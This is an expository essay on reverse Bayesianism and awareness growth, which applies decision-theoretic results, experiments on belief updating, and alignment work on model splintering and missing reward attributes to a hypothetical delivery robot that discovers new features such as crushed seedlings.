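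Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, close the gap by assuming that the outcome of each act is statistically independent of the outcomes of the others, as with separate slot machines. Let αᵢ be the probability that act i leads to the new consequence, and let p and p̂ be the old and new probabilities of a state. Then for every old state s,

p̂(s) = p(s) × ∏ (1 − αᵢ)

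where the product runs over all the acts. For a new state, let I be the set of acts that lead to the new consequence there. If at least one act does not, then

p̂(s) = ∏ αᵢ (for i in I) × ∏ (1 − αᵢ) (for i not in I) × p(C(s))

where C(s) is the set of old states that agree with s about the acts outside I. If every act leads to the new consequence, the probability is simply the product of all the αᵢ. The table applies these formulas to the two routes.

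| Route A | Route B | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 | 0.18 |
| crushed | 9 minutes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 | 0.08 |
| 6 minutes | crushed | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.135 |
| 10 minutes | crushed | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 | 0.045 |
| crushed | crushed | 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.02 |

Route A is worth −6.3 + 0.1u, as before. Route B is now worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2u = −7.2 + 0.2u. Route A is better whenever u is below 9. Even an instant delivery that damages nothing is worth only 0, so the robot can choose route A without knowing how bad it is to crush seedlings. This works because route A is both faster and less likely to do damage.

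Independence could easily fail here. Rain might slow the robot down on route A and also make it skid into the garden on route B. Suppose the probability of crushing seedlings on both routes is still 0.02. The states in which the robot would crush them only on route B then have a total probability of 0.18. Route A could take 6 minutes in all of those states, or 10 minutes in all of them. Without independence, the value of route A could be anywhere from −6.84 + 0.1u to −6.12 + 0.1u.

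According to Chakravarty and colleagues, whether the assumption is realistic depends on the acts. The risk that fracking contaminates groundwater probably has little to do with the risk that imported liquefied gas catches fire. But the risks of contracting HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

If an engineer knows how strongly the outcomes correlate, that can replace the assumption of independence. Suppose the robot discovers a new act that leads to some known consequence with probability δ. The probability that this happens together with an old state s is

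δp(s) + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)p(s)(1 − p(s)))

where ρ is the correlation between the two. Let δ be 0.1 and p(s) be 0.25. Under independence, ρ is zero and the two occur together 2.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to about 6.4%.

In their earlier paper, Chakravarty and colleagues apply this to a safety regulator. A company carries out two activities, and the regulator sets a level of care x between 0 and 1 for each. Care costs x² and reduces expected harm from πz to πz(1 − x), where π is the probability of harm and z is its size. Total cost is lowest at x = πz/2.

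Let z be 1, and suppose the regulator believes that activity 1 is safe and that activity 2 causes harm with probability 0.3. The standard for activity 2 is therefore 0.15. The regulator then discovers that activity 1 causes harm with probability 0.2. Under independence, the probability and standard for activity 2 stay the same. Without independence, the ratio rule implies only that activity 2 alone causes harm with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, while the probability that both cause harm could be anything up to 0.2. The right standard for activity 2 could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.22, even though the regulator has learned nothing new about it directly.

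Discovering a third activity does not cause this problem. It refines the old states without taking probability from them, so the old standards remain correct whether or not the activities are independent.

In all these results, when the agent discovers a new consequence, it somehow also learns how probable that consequence is under each act. A regulator with years of accident records might come close to knowing these probabilities, but a robot that has just found one crushed seedling under its wheels would not.

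### Discoveries that rule out old states

Karni and Vierø's theorem assumes that every state the agent considered possible remains possible after the discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø's 2020 paper drops this assumption because scientific discoveries often violate it. Physicists once expected light to travel at different speeds in different directions through a substance called the aether. Michelson and Morley compared the speeds and found no difference. Their result was new to physics, and it also ruled out states that physicists had considered possible.

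Their main example is an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. The athlete is certain to be fit to compete in a year, and thinks the drug gives a 50% chance of competing next month, which is impossible without it. Each state lists the result of taking the drug, then the result of not taking it. The two feasible states are (month, year) and (year, year), each with probability 0.5. The athlete then learns that the drug is highly addictive. Anyone who takes it will need rehabilitation and so cannot compete next month, and some people never compete again. The discovery removes (month, year) from the feasible states and adds (never, year), while (year, year) remains.

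To allow for this, Karni and colleagues weaken the consistency axiom. It now applies only when the two bets pay the same in the new states and in the old states that the discovery rules out. Without the second condition, an agent might have preferred one bet only because of what it paid in a state that is now impossible. The theorem's ratio rule therefore covers only the old states that remain possible. In the athlete's case only one remains, so there is no ratio to preserve.

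The delivery robot could make a similar discovery. Suppose a map shows that it can finish route A in 6 minutes only by driving across the seedlings. If the robot still kept the old 3 to 1 ratio, it would give a probability of 0.675 to a 6-minute trip that leaves them unharmed, which is impossible. Suppose it now expects a 10-minute trip 25% of the time and crushed seedlings the other 75%. Route A is then worth −2.5 + 0.75u, and it beats route B only if u is above about −8.7, up from −27 before.

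Karni and colleagues justify this all-or-nothing treatment by arguing that evidence can prove a hypothesis false but can only support a true one. An agent should therefore delete the states that a discovery falsifies and keep its relative beliefs about the rest. That seems too strict, since a discovery can make an old state much less likely without excluding it. If most 6-minute trips cross the seedlings but a few go around them, the old ratio of beliefs is still wrong.

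They also consider an agent that first adds the new states and later removes the old ones by ordinary conditionalisation. It can end up with the same beliefs, but the delay matters if it has to act in between. An athlete who has heard that the drug might end a career, but hasn't yet realized that it rules out competing next month, may still decide to take it. Once the athlete takes both facts into account, the drug is the worse choice, because taking it leads to competing in a year or never, while abstaining guarantees competing in a year.

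### What people do in experiments

People often break Bayes' rule in experiments, so they might not follow its reverse either. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Reverse Bayesianism* with 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. The participants watched 20 draws from an urn without being told that it held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. They then estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers.

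The experimenters then brought out a second urn, which they had kept hidden. It contained 15 balls with a new prize, worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. They poured these balls into the first urn and asked for new estimates.

Surprising people in an experiment without deceiving them is difficult, so Becker and colleagues used two versions. In one, they told participants that the original urn contained exactly two prizes, then drew the ball that determined the first payment before revealing the second urn. In the other, they warned participants that new balls might be added at any time, and the surprise affected the first payment.

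Participants clearly reacted to the new balls, lowering their estimates for the old prizes by averages of 7.5 to 13.6 percentage points, close to the true falls of 8 and 12 points. The ratio between the two estimates hardly changed. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023), a later presentation of the same work, reports average changes in the ratio between −0.04 and 0.02 for the four combinations of version and prize. The change was statistically significant only among people who had been warned and then saw the high prize. It was tiny even in that group, although 61 people moved the ratio in one direction and only 29 in the other. In a Bayesian test, the evidence favored no change in all four groups, by factors of about 7 to 16.

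These are averages, but the rule applies to individuals. Only 68 of 343 participants kept their ratio exactly constant, and most of the others changed it a little in one direction or the other. The results therefore fit a population that follows the rule with some noise, not one in which everybody calculates the ratio correctly.

The warning had little effect on people's estimates. Of the 193 people who knew that new prizes might appear, 182 gave estimates for the two known prizes that added up to 100%, which left no room for a third. Yet the warned group asked for more to sell a draw, about 135 to 138 tokens compared with 110 in the other version. Becker and colleagues read this as hope outweighing fear of the unknown, but they caution that asking people for selling prices tends to inflate the value they place on uncertain prospects.

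In a second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School each made 30 draws from four virtual urns, which held marbles of two to four colors. After every draw, they estimated the probability of each color they had seen and of any other color. Becker and colleagues ran 11 tests of whether the ratios between known colors changed when a new one appeared, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's. Some of the Bayesian tests barely favored either hypothesis, and many people whose ratios stayed constant had not changed any of their estimates, perhaps because a button let them refill their previous answers.

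The students did make a systematic mistake about the total probability of new things, which the ratio rule doesn't determine. Once a new color had appeared, they gave that color and any further new colors a higher combined probability than they had just given to "any other color." People judge a possibility to be more likely once they see it broken into parts, which psychologists call unpacking. An engineer who asks people how often a newly discovered problem will occur may therefore get estimates that are too high.

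Laboratory experiments by Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does exposure to unawareness affect risk preferences?*, and later by Araujo and Piermont (2023) have also tested the other half of the theorem, that preferences between old lotteries stay the same when people become aware of new possibilities. Ma and Schipper could not reject the assumption that risk preferences stay the same. But as Schipper points out, their participants became aware only of additional outcomes in some lotteries, which is much less likely to change what a person wants than having a child.

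The urn experiments have a similar limitation. The experimenters added balls and took none away, so the old prizes kept their proportions, and anyone who understood the procedure had a good reason to follow the ratio rule. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, also examines situations where a regime change is possible, so the old world may no longer be part of the new one. In those situations, people eventually gave up their model of the old world and adopted a completely different one. The ratio rule seems to describe people well when they can see that a discovery leaves the old facts in place, but poorly when the discovery might change those facts.

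## When the discovery should change what was learned before

The ratio rule keeps the old odds, and the theorem behind it also keeps the old trade-offs between consequences. The old odds may be wrong because the discovery is evidence about something the agent already had an opinion on, and the old trade-offs may be wrong because a weight learned before the discovery absorbed the effect of the missing feature. The second problem is worse for a value learner, because learning the exact value of the new feature does not correct the old weight.

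### A clue in the new distinction

Steele and Stefánsson continue their cinema example. You think tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that the difficulty of the language matters too. You consider the cinema's owner simple-minded, so easy language seems much more likely than difficult. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

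They give no probabilities, so these are illustrative. Suppose you start with 0.5 each for thriller and comedy. You give easy language a probability of 0.8, and you think 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The odds have moved from 1 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, although nobody has told you anything about tonight's film.

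The cinema example is a refinement, but the rule can also fail for expansions. In another of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone points out that they might be planning your surprise party, which makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship.

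A defender of the rule could say that you already knew about the owner and about thrillers, so you are only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had not thought of language as a way for a film to be difficult, and the inference needed that link. They also seem right to add, in their book, that if your earlier beliefs were flawed, it is unclear why you should preserve their ratios.

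Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, defends the rule by dividing the change into two steps. Suppose you have worked out the chances of two horses in a race and then hear that a third has entered, about which you know nothing. Bradley argues that this gives you no reason to change the relative odds of the first two. The new possibility may later lead you to further inferences that change those odds, but that is a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson had already considered this defense and called it ad hoc, because the second step would be a change of mind without new evidence.

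For a machine, this dispute is mostly about how to describe the calculation, since an engineer could program both steps and still end up at 0.62. The practical risk is that the engineer programs only the first step, because it has a simple formula, while the second requires the robot to search everything it already knows for connections to the new feature.

### Same numbers, opposite answers

*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives two examples that cause more trouble. In one, you are staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and give each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there could be another tenant.

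If the landlord is still as likely to be singing as Bob, and also as likely as "a tenant", then Bob and "a tenant" must have the same probability, which leaves zero for the other tenant. One of the ratios has to change. The natural choice is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, perhaps at 0.4 each, and give the other tenant 0.2. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises to 0.6.

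Suppose someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You give heads and tails 0.5 each, and because you think the tails side always shows a lion, you give "lion" 0.5 too. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The starting numbers and logical relations are the same as in the shower example, with heads as the landlord, tails as "a tenant" and the lion as Bob. But the solution used there would give heads 0.4 and tails 0.6, which is absurd for a fair coin. Heads should stay at 0.5, and the probability given to Stonehenge should come from the lion, which might fall to 0.4.

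A rule that uses only the old probabilities and their logical relations has to treat both examples alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

The delivery robot can face the same choice. Suppose the chance of crushing seedlings on route A is 0.25. If every version of the route crosses the garden, crushing is equally likely on 6-minute and 10-minute trips, and the odds between harmless trips of each length stay at 3 to 1. If only the fast version crosses it, all the trips that crush seedlings are 6-minute ones. The robot should then give 0.5 to a harmless 6-minute trip and 0.25 to a 10-minute trip, which makes the odds 2 to 1. The effect on the decision is small. Route A beats route B if a trip that crushes seedlings is worth more than −14, compared with −15 under the ratio rule.

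Mahtani thinks people have attitudes even towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. If you were visiting what looked like communal housing for the first time, you would be only mildly surprised to hear another tenant shout from the shower. If you were in a small flat shared by two close friends, where you had often stayed, you would be astonished. On this view, your earlier attitude explains how surprised you are and determines how your probabilities should change.

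Bradley calls the objection "completely sound" but rejects this solution. A person who has never heard of quetzals might accept an even bet on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q", but that habit would not justify a degree of belief of 0.5 that quetzals can fly. Similarly, a neural network's score for crushed seedlings may not be justified, because the network will produce one whether or not anything in its training supports it.

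### Choosing a counterpart for the old event

Bradley prefers a proposal by the philosopher Joe Roussos, in which the agent chooses an embedding before applying the ratio rule. An embedding maps each old event to one counterpart among the new ones. In the shower example, the old event "Bob, the tenant" becomes "Bob". In the coin example, the old event "tails, with a lion" becomes "tails, with either picture". Each map gives a consistent answer, and the contradiction arises only if the agent uses both kinds at once.

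Bradley acknowledges that the theory still has to explain why one map is better than another. In the coin example, one map is better because the picture has no effect on how a coin lands. The agent cannot get this fact about coins from the old probabilities.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, the philosopher Chloé de Canson argues that every case of awareness growth is a refinement. Suppose you have never heard of short stories, and you receive a wrapped book and wonder whether it is a novel or poetry. According to de Canson, your possibilities already included "something else", and learning about short stories splits that possibility in two, much as the green ball split "a new color" in the urn example.

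Other philosophers object that there is no principled way to assign a probability to "something else". De Canson replies that this is sometimes quite easy, and that many ordinary claims are just as hard to assign a probability to. Reserving probability for "something else" would prevent the shower puzzle, because anyone who had reserved some for another tenant would not have given Bob and "a tenant" the same probability. But the cinema example would still be a counterexample to the ratio rule, because it was a refinement to begin with. De Canson writes about how to represent awareness growth and takes no position on the rule.

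Even an obvious choice of map may not be enough. In the master's thesis *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) imagines a game-show contestant, Jill, who has to say in which historical period Offa of Mercia ruled. She has no idea, so she makes each period's probability proportional to its length. She thinks the Middle Ages ran from 750 to 1400, which is 650 of the 2,000 years in question, so she gives them a probability of 0.325. She gives the Modern Period, the last 200 years, a probability of 0.1. Her odds for the Middle Ages against the Modern Period are therefore 3.25 to 1.

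A friend then mentions the early, high and late Middle Ages, and Jill realises that the period started earlier than she thought. If she moves the start to 500, the probability rises to 0.45 and the odds to 4.5 to 1. The map is still sound, since the Middle Ages clearly correspond to their three parts, but the discovery changed the calculation behind the old number. Romanovskiy suggests that when the rule fails like this, the agent should take it as a sign that it set up the problem badly and set it up again. A robot could do this only if it had stored both its probabilities and how it arrived at them.

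### Dropping a prior held with 99% confidence

An agent can also abandon its old odds because of a very small doubt about them. In Schipper's 2025 model, the agent assigns a probability to each of several priors and acts on the most probable one.

Suppose the agent is 99% confident in a prior that gives an event p a probability of 1/2, and 1% confident in a prior that gives p a probability of 2/3. It acts on the first prior, so it treats p and not-p as equally likely. Then it becomes aware of a second event, q, which makes four states: p with q, p without q, not-p with q, and not-p without q.

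The ratio rule requires only that p keep its total probability, so each prior has many possible updates. For the first prior, the agent considers 100 of them, numbered 1 to 100. Update n gives each of the two states with q a probability of (n − 1)/(2n), and each of the two states without q 1/(2n).

All of these updates keep the probability of p at 1/2. When n is 2, every state has a probability of 1/4, and when n is 100, the four probabilities are 0.495, 0.005, 0.495 and 0.005. The agent divides its 99% confidence in the first prior equally among these updates, so each gets 0.99%. For the second prior, it considers only one update, (3/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which gets the whole 1%. The agent acts on this update because it is now the most probable, and the odds of p rise from 1:1 to 2:1. To an outsider, the agent seems to have broken the ratio rule, although it followed the rule for both priors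 and for its confidence in them.

The doubt can be as small as one likes. If the agent gives the second prior a probability of 1/N and divides the rest among N updates of the first, each of those gets (1 − 1/N)/N, which is always less than 1/N. (The worked example in Schipper's paper prints the second prior's update as (2/4, 1/4, 1/16, 3/16), which would put p at 3/4. The version above comes from an earlier illustration in the paper and keeps p at 2/3. The argument is the same with either.)

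The jump happens only because the agent acts on the single most probable option. An agent that averaged over all the options would put p at about 0.502 both before and after the discovery. Schipper acknowledges that picking the most likely prior gives the model a non-Bayesian flavor, but suggests that it may suit transformative experiences, after which people might reasonably reconsider their earlier beliefs. For engineers it is more of a warning, because many learning systems keep only their best-fitting setting, and adding a feature to one could change its old weights merely because the new weight has many possible values.

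### When the ratio rule is safe

Steele and Stefánsson's book gives two conditions that together guarantee the rule for a pair of old events, A and B. Let P and P⁺ be the probabilities before and after the discovery. Let T stand for everything the agent used to think possible, and N for the newly discovered possibilities. The first condition is that the old probabilities still hold within T:

P⁺(A | T) = P(A) and P⁺(B | T) = P(B)

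The second condition is that N either excludes both A and B or contains them in their old ratio. The ratio rule then follows by arithmetic. Steele and Stefánsson therefore present this as a description of when the rule holds, not as a requirement of rationality.

The coin fails the first condition. You used to think only heads or lion was possible, and given that one of those two comes up, the probability of lion is now 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, instead of 0.5. The film also fails it, because the old possibilities still cover everything and the probability of a thriller has risen to 0.62.

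To apply these conditions, the agent has to know something about what produced the old odds. The rule is safe in the urn experiments, which only added balls. It is unsafe if the discovery offers a new explanation for old evidence, as in the surprise party example, or if the new possibility takes its probability from only one of the old ones, as in the Stonehenge example.

### A weight that includes a missing feature

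Suppose the delivery robot's customers lose 0.6 units of utility for each minute they wait and 2 for each unit of noise the robot makes. On every training route, the robot made 0.2 units of noise per minute but recorded only the time.

Let w be the true weight on time t, v the true weight on noise n, and s the amount of noise per minute. The value of a route is wt + vn. In training n was always st, so

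wt + vn = wt + vst = (w + vs)t

The learner therefore finds a weight on time of

w + vs = −0.6 + (−2 × 0.2) = −1

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. As with driving time and battery charge earlier, the robot cannot learn from choices among the training routes that 40% of its −1 per minute is a penalty for noise.

The error matters once the robot finds a quiet route. Suppose it can take a street for 6 minutes, making 1.2 units of noise, or a smooth canal path for 9 minutes, making none.

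| Weights | Street | Canal path |
|---|---|---|
| True: −0.6 per minute, −2 per unit of noise | −6 | −5.4 |
| Learned: −1 per minute | −6 | −9 |
| Old weight kept, noise added: −1 and −2 | −8.4 | −9 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, customers would choose the canal path about 65% of the time, but the robot predicts about 5%.

In the last row, someone then tells the robot exactly how much people dislike noise. If the robot adds the correct weight of −2 but keeps its old weight on time, it counts the noise twice and still takes the street. To decide correctly, it also has to reduce the weight on time to −0.6.

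The training data did establish that w + 0.2v = −1, and the robot should preserve this equation instead of its old weight on time. If the noise weight v turns out to be −1 per unit, the time weight w is −0.8 per minute, but if v is −4, w is only −0.2. The street is worth −6 in either case, because it resembles the training routes, while the canal path is worth −9 − 1.8v. The canal path is therefore better if v is below about −1.67. A robot that kept its old weight on time would not switch until v was below −2.5.

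This does not quite contradict Karni and Vierø's theorem, under which preferences between old consequences stay the same. If "a 9-minute trip" always meant 9 minutes with the usual 1.8 units of noise, it is still worth −9. The mistake is to give a silent 9-minute trip the same value. The robot has to choose the right counterpart for an old outcome, just as Bradley's agent has to choose one for an old event.

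### How much to suspect an old weight

Noise would rarely be exactly proportional to time. In ordinary linear regression, the formula still holds if s is the average slope of noise on time. When the data are choices between pairs, the variation in noise that time doesn't explain causes a further error, because the learner treats it as randomness in people's choices.

For example, suppose the routes in every pair differ by one minute. In half of the pairs the slower route is noisier by 0.7 units, and in the other half it is quieter by 0.3. On average, the slower route is still noisier by 0.2 units. In the first half the faster route is better by 0.6 + 1.4 = 2, so people pick it 88% of the time. In the second half it is better by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so they pick it 50% of the time. Overall, they pick the faster route about 69% of the time, so the learner estimates that each extra minute makes a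 route worse by 0.8. The true value is 0.6, and the simple formula gives 1.

The slope s depends only on the training routes, so an engineer can estimate it from recordings of them without asking anyone. A large slope is a reason to distrust the old weight, even before anyone knows the value of the new feature. When s is zero, the formula gives no reason to change the old weight. No training route crushed any seedlings, so s is zero for crushed seedlings, and discovering them does not cast doubt on the weight of −1 per minute.

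That reassurance depends on the effects of the features being additive. Suppose every training parcel contained books, and the robot now has to deliver ice cream. The contents never varied in training, so the slope is zero, but a minute's delay matters much more when the contents are melting. The old weight was correct for books, but the training data could not show whether it would hold for anything else.

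### When one concept becomes two

A discovery can also split the concept a learner is supposed to value. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the broader problem model splintering. It occurs when a concept or reward that was clear in a rough model becomes ambiguous in a more detailed one.

In Armstrong's formal account, a model consists of a set of features F, a set of environments E (the combinations of feature values that the model allows), and a probability distribution Q over those environments. A simple model of gases might have pressure, volume and temperature as features, with Q expressing the law that relates them. A better model also distinguishes types of gas, so "a liter of gas at standard temperature and pressure" splits into a liter of nitrogen, a liter of oxygen and so on.

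To compare an old model with its replacement, Armstrong uses a map q from new environments to the old ones they correspond to. Some new environments may have no old counterpart. If R is the old reward, the new reward R* should satisfy

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that has one. If there is a single natural way to extend R* to the remaining environments, the reward carries over. Otherwise it has splintered.

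For example, suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points for each parcel "delivered" and loses 1 per minute. In every training run, either a customer took the parcel at the door or the robot brought it back. Then it reaches an empty house after 6 minutes. "Delivered" could mean that the parcel is at the right address, or that the customer has it. Both readings give the same score for every past trip, but leaving the parcel on the doorstep would score 10 − 6 = 4 on the first reading and −6 on the second.

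If the robot could wait 5 minutes and hand the parcel over, the trip would be worth 10 − 11 = −1 on either reading. It should leave the parcel only if the first reading is more than 50% likely. Past trips cannot make either reading more likely, because both predict them equally well. The robot could train a classifier for each reading and ask people which one they meant, but their answers would be new information.

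Armstrong's definition does not settle what counts as "natural", which is the hard part. A programmer might find the first reading simpler because a position sensor can check it, while most customers would probably choose the second. Armstrong's slides on the framework list further weaknesses, including that its category-theory version does not incorporate improvements to Q and that transitions between models are not easy to understand.

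Splitting a concept is riskier when a system is optimizing for it. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. If a designer decides that they lack "true happiness", a system that maximizes true happiness would have no reason to protect the happiness they do have, and could sacrifice it for any other goal, even though the change might look like just a more precise description. When a preference could be extended in several ways, the essay suggests a conservative mix of them.

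### Translating a utility function into a new model

Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* proposes a way for a machine to carry its values into a new model by itself. Each model consists of a finite set of states and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. The machine looks for maps between the old and new states that make the effects of actions match as closely as possible across the two models. It then uses those maps to translate its utility function.

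The maps can be probabilistic. If φ(s | s*) is the degree to which a new state s* corresponds to an old state s, and U is the old utility function, the new one is

U*(s*) = Σ φ(s | s*) U(s)

where the sum runs over the old states. If a new state corresponds 70% to a 6-minute trip and 30% to a 10-minute trip, its value is 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × (−10) = −7.2.

This works well if the new model describes the same things in more detail. A robot that knew only which room it was in could learn to track its position within the room and still value being in the right room. But the new values are averages of old ones, so they can never fall outside the old range. If the robot's old states were trips worth −6, −9 and −10, no new state can be worth less than −10, even one in which the robot flattens a whole garden.

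The method also matches states by how they behave, which may have little to do with what people care about. Crushing seedlings does not affect how long a trip takes or where the robot can go next, so the closest match for a 6-minute trip that crushes seedlings is an ordinary 6-minute trip. The translation therefore gives the seedling-crushing trip a value of −6, which puts zero weight on the seedlings. It also gives a silent 9-minute trip the same −9 as a noisy one, which preserves the error in the old weight on time.

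The robot could avoid this by translating only the values of trips that resemble its training routes. A 9-minute trip with the usual noise would keep its value of −9, while a silent one would be worth −9 − 1.8v. The translation would then not determine v or the value of crushing seedlings, so the robot would need a starting value for each.

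## Giving the new feature a starting value

Once the delivery robot can detect crushed seedlings, its formula needs a weight for them, and the training data cannot supply one. An engineer could set the weight to zero, use the average of the weights the robot has already learned, derive it from known consequences, or estimate it from how people valued other features. All four methods are guesses, but they go wrong in different situations.

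### Zero

There is a good case for starting at zero, because most new features don't matter to the people a robot serves. A delivery robot's camera can detect thousands of properties of a street, such as the color of the front doors and the number of parked bicycles, and customers waiting for a parcel care about almost none of them. A robot that penalized them all could barely make deliveries. Starting at zero also does little harm if evidence arrives quickly, as it did for the robot arm of Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, which immediately used an earlier push to correct the value.

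A starting value of zero is dangerous when the robot optimizes for a long time without changing it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, and people want more of each one. The robot's goal includes only some of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and a cost function that rises with every attribute limits which worlds are feasible. Once the robot reaches that limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

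Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the state would not be final, because the robot could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score higher.

In the paper's example, a website's designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best design sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. If the goal includes only revenue and engagement, optimizing it raises those two to about 7.07 each, while the others fall. If the others stop at zero, the total is about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes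 the goal includes.

For the delivery robot, the missing attribute is intact seedlings. If that attribute has a weight of zero, the robot will drive over a whole bed to save a second. The theorem depends on this trade-off, because the robot would have no reason to crush the seedlings if sparing them took no extra time.

A missing attribute can end at its minimum without causing a disaster. The second theorem gives two conditions under which utility ends up below any chosen level. First, for every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and have at least that utility must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than that level, typically because of diminishing returns. Second, the minimum of some missing attribute must be low enough.

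Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when such goals do harm. Suppose utility is happiness x plus beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. A system that maximizes only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the system starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2), because beauty reaches zero before its loss outweighs the gain in happiness. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to separate them. It is too strong because it fails for any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimizing the wrong goal can clearly do harm there too.

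Neth's first objection means that in practice the harm from a zero weight depends on how much there is to lose. A fleet that plans routes through every garden in a city can do far more damage than a robot that passes one small flower bed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the robot keeps every missing attribute at its original level, because any gain in its score is then a real gain. But they acknowledge that this is difficult when the attributes are many and unknown.

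Replacing the zero with an arbitrary negative number isn't enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that include every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper proves that, when the feasible outcomes are bounded, some goal that rewards every attribute has as its optimum the Pareto-optimal outcome people like least. For example, a restaurant's purchasing system might have a goal that includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves only that such goals exist and doesn't estimate how often training would produce one. Still, a weight of −0.01 on crushing the seedlings would leave the robot behaving almost as it did with zero.

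### The average of what is known

An agent that knows nothing about a new situation could assume the situation is about as good as those it already knows. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn this assumption into an algorithm in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. Their agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It acts in episodes of H steps and returns to the same starting point after each one. For every state it knows, it keeps an estimate of the reward still to come and an optimistic version meant to be at least as high as the true value.

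The paper calls its method noninformative value expansion. It works as follows:

1. In a known state, the agent takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate.
2. If it lands in a state it has never seen, it takes the action with the highest average estimate across the known states.
3. After the episode, it adds the new state to its list and gives it the average of the known states' values. Actions it has not yet tried there get a bonus of H, the most that an episode can pay.
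4. It updates its estimates from the rewards it received, and the bonus for an action shrinks as the agent repeats it.

The method relies on what the paper calls the homeland condition, which is that, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known state. The name comes from the paper's example of a spacecraft leaving its home planet when most places it could reach are worse.

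It may seem odd to assume that new states are probably below average and then score them as average. The reason is that the two kinds of error have different consequences. If an estimate is too high, the agent tries the state, gets less than it expected and corrects the estimate. If it is too low, the agent may avoid the state forever and never find out. The algorithm therefore needs estimates that are never below the truth, and the homeland condition supplies them:

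average optimistic estimate ≥ average true value of known states ≥ true value of the new state

Multiplying the average by any factor below 1 can break this chain. If every step in every state gives a reward of 1, all states have the same value, so even 99% of the average could be too low.

The paper's main result is a bound on regret, the total reward the agent loses compared with an ideal agent that knew everything from the start. Over T episodes, the bound grows roughly with the square root of T once T is large, so the bound on average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, roughly halving when the agent runs four times as long. This growth rate is comparable to that of the best algorithms for agents that know every state in advance, although discovering the states adds a term to the bound.

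The guarantee requires that any action in any state has some chance of leading to any other state. With high probability, the agent then discovers every state within the first √T episodes (for example, the first 100 of 10,000). This assumption also rules out traps. The agent can lose at most one episode's reward to a terrible state, because it starts again afterwards. But a delivery robot that drives into a canal can't start its next trip from the depot. The method is designed to explore efficiently and doesn't protect against a single disaster.

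If the average is used for the seedlings, a trip that crushes them is rated better than an ordinary 9-minute trip. The robot's known trips are worth −6, −9 and −10, which average about −8.3. With that value, route A beats route B however likely the damage is. The algorithm would correct the value if crushing seedlings lowered the reward it received, but the robot's rewards come from its own formula, so the value would stay until a person changed it.

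Averaging the weights instead of the trips doesn't help, because the average depends on the units. The robot's weight on time is −1 per minute, or −1/60 per second, and neither number has any bearing on how it should weigh seedlings.

### Deriving a value from existing ones

Sometimes the new feature matters because of consequences the robot already values. Suppose the company replaces any seedlings its robots crush, and each replacement delays another customer by 5 minutes. At −1 per minute of delay, crushing the seedlings is worth −5. The robot can calculate this once it learns what happens after the damage, without new information about what people want.

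The derived value covers only the listed consequences. It leaves out the gardener's disappointment, because nothing in the robot's formula measures that. It also inherits any error in the old weights. If part of the −1 per minute is really a penalty for noise, as in the earlier example, a silent 5-minute delay is worth only −3.

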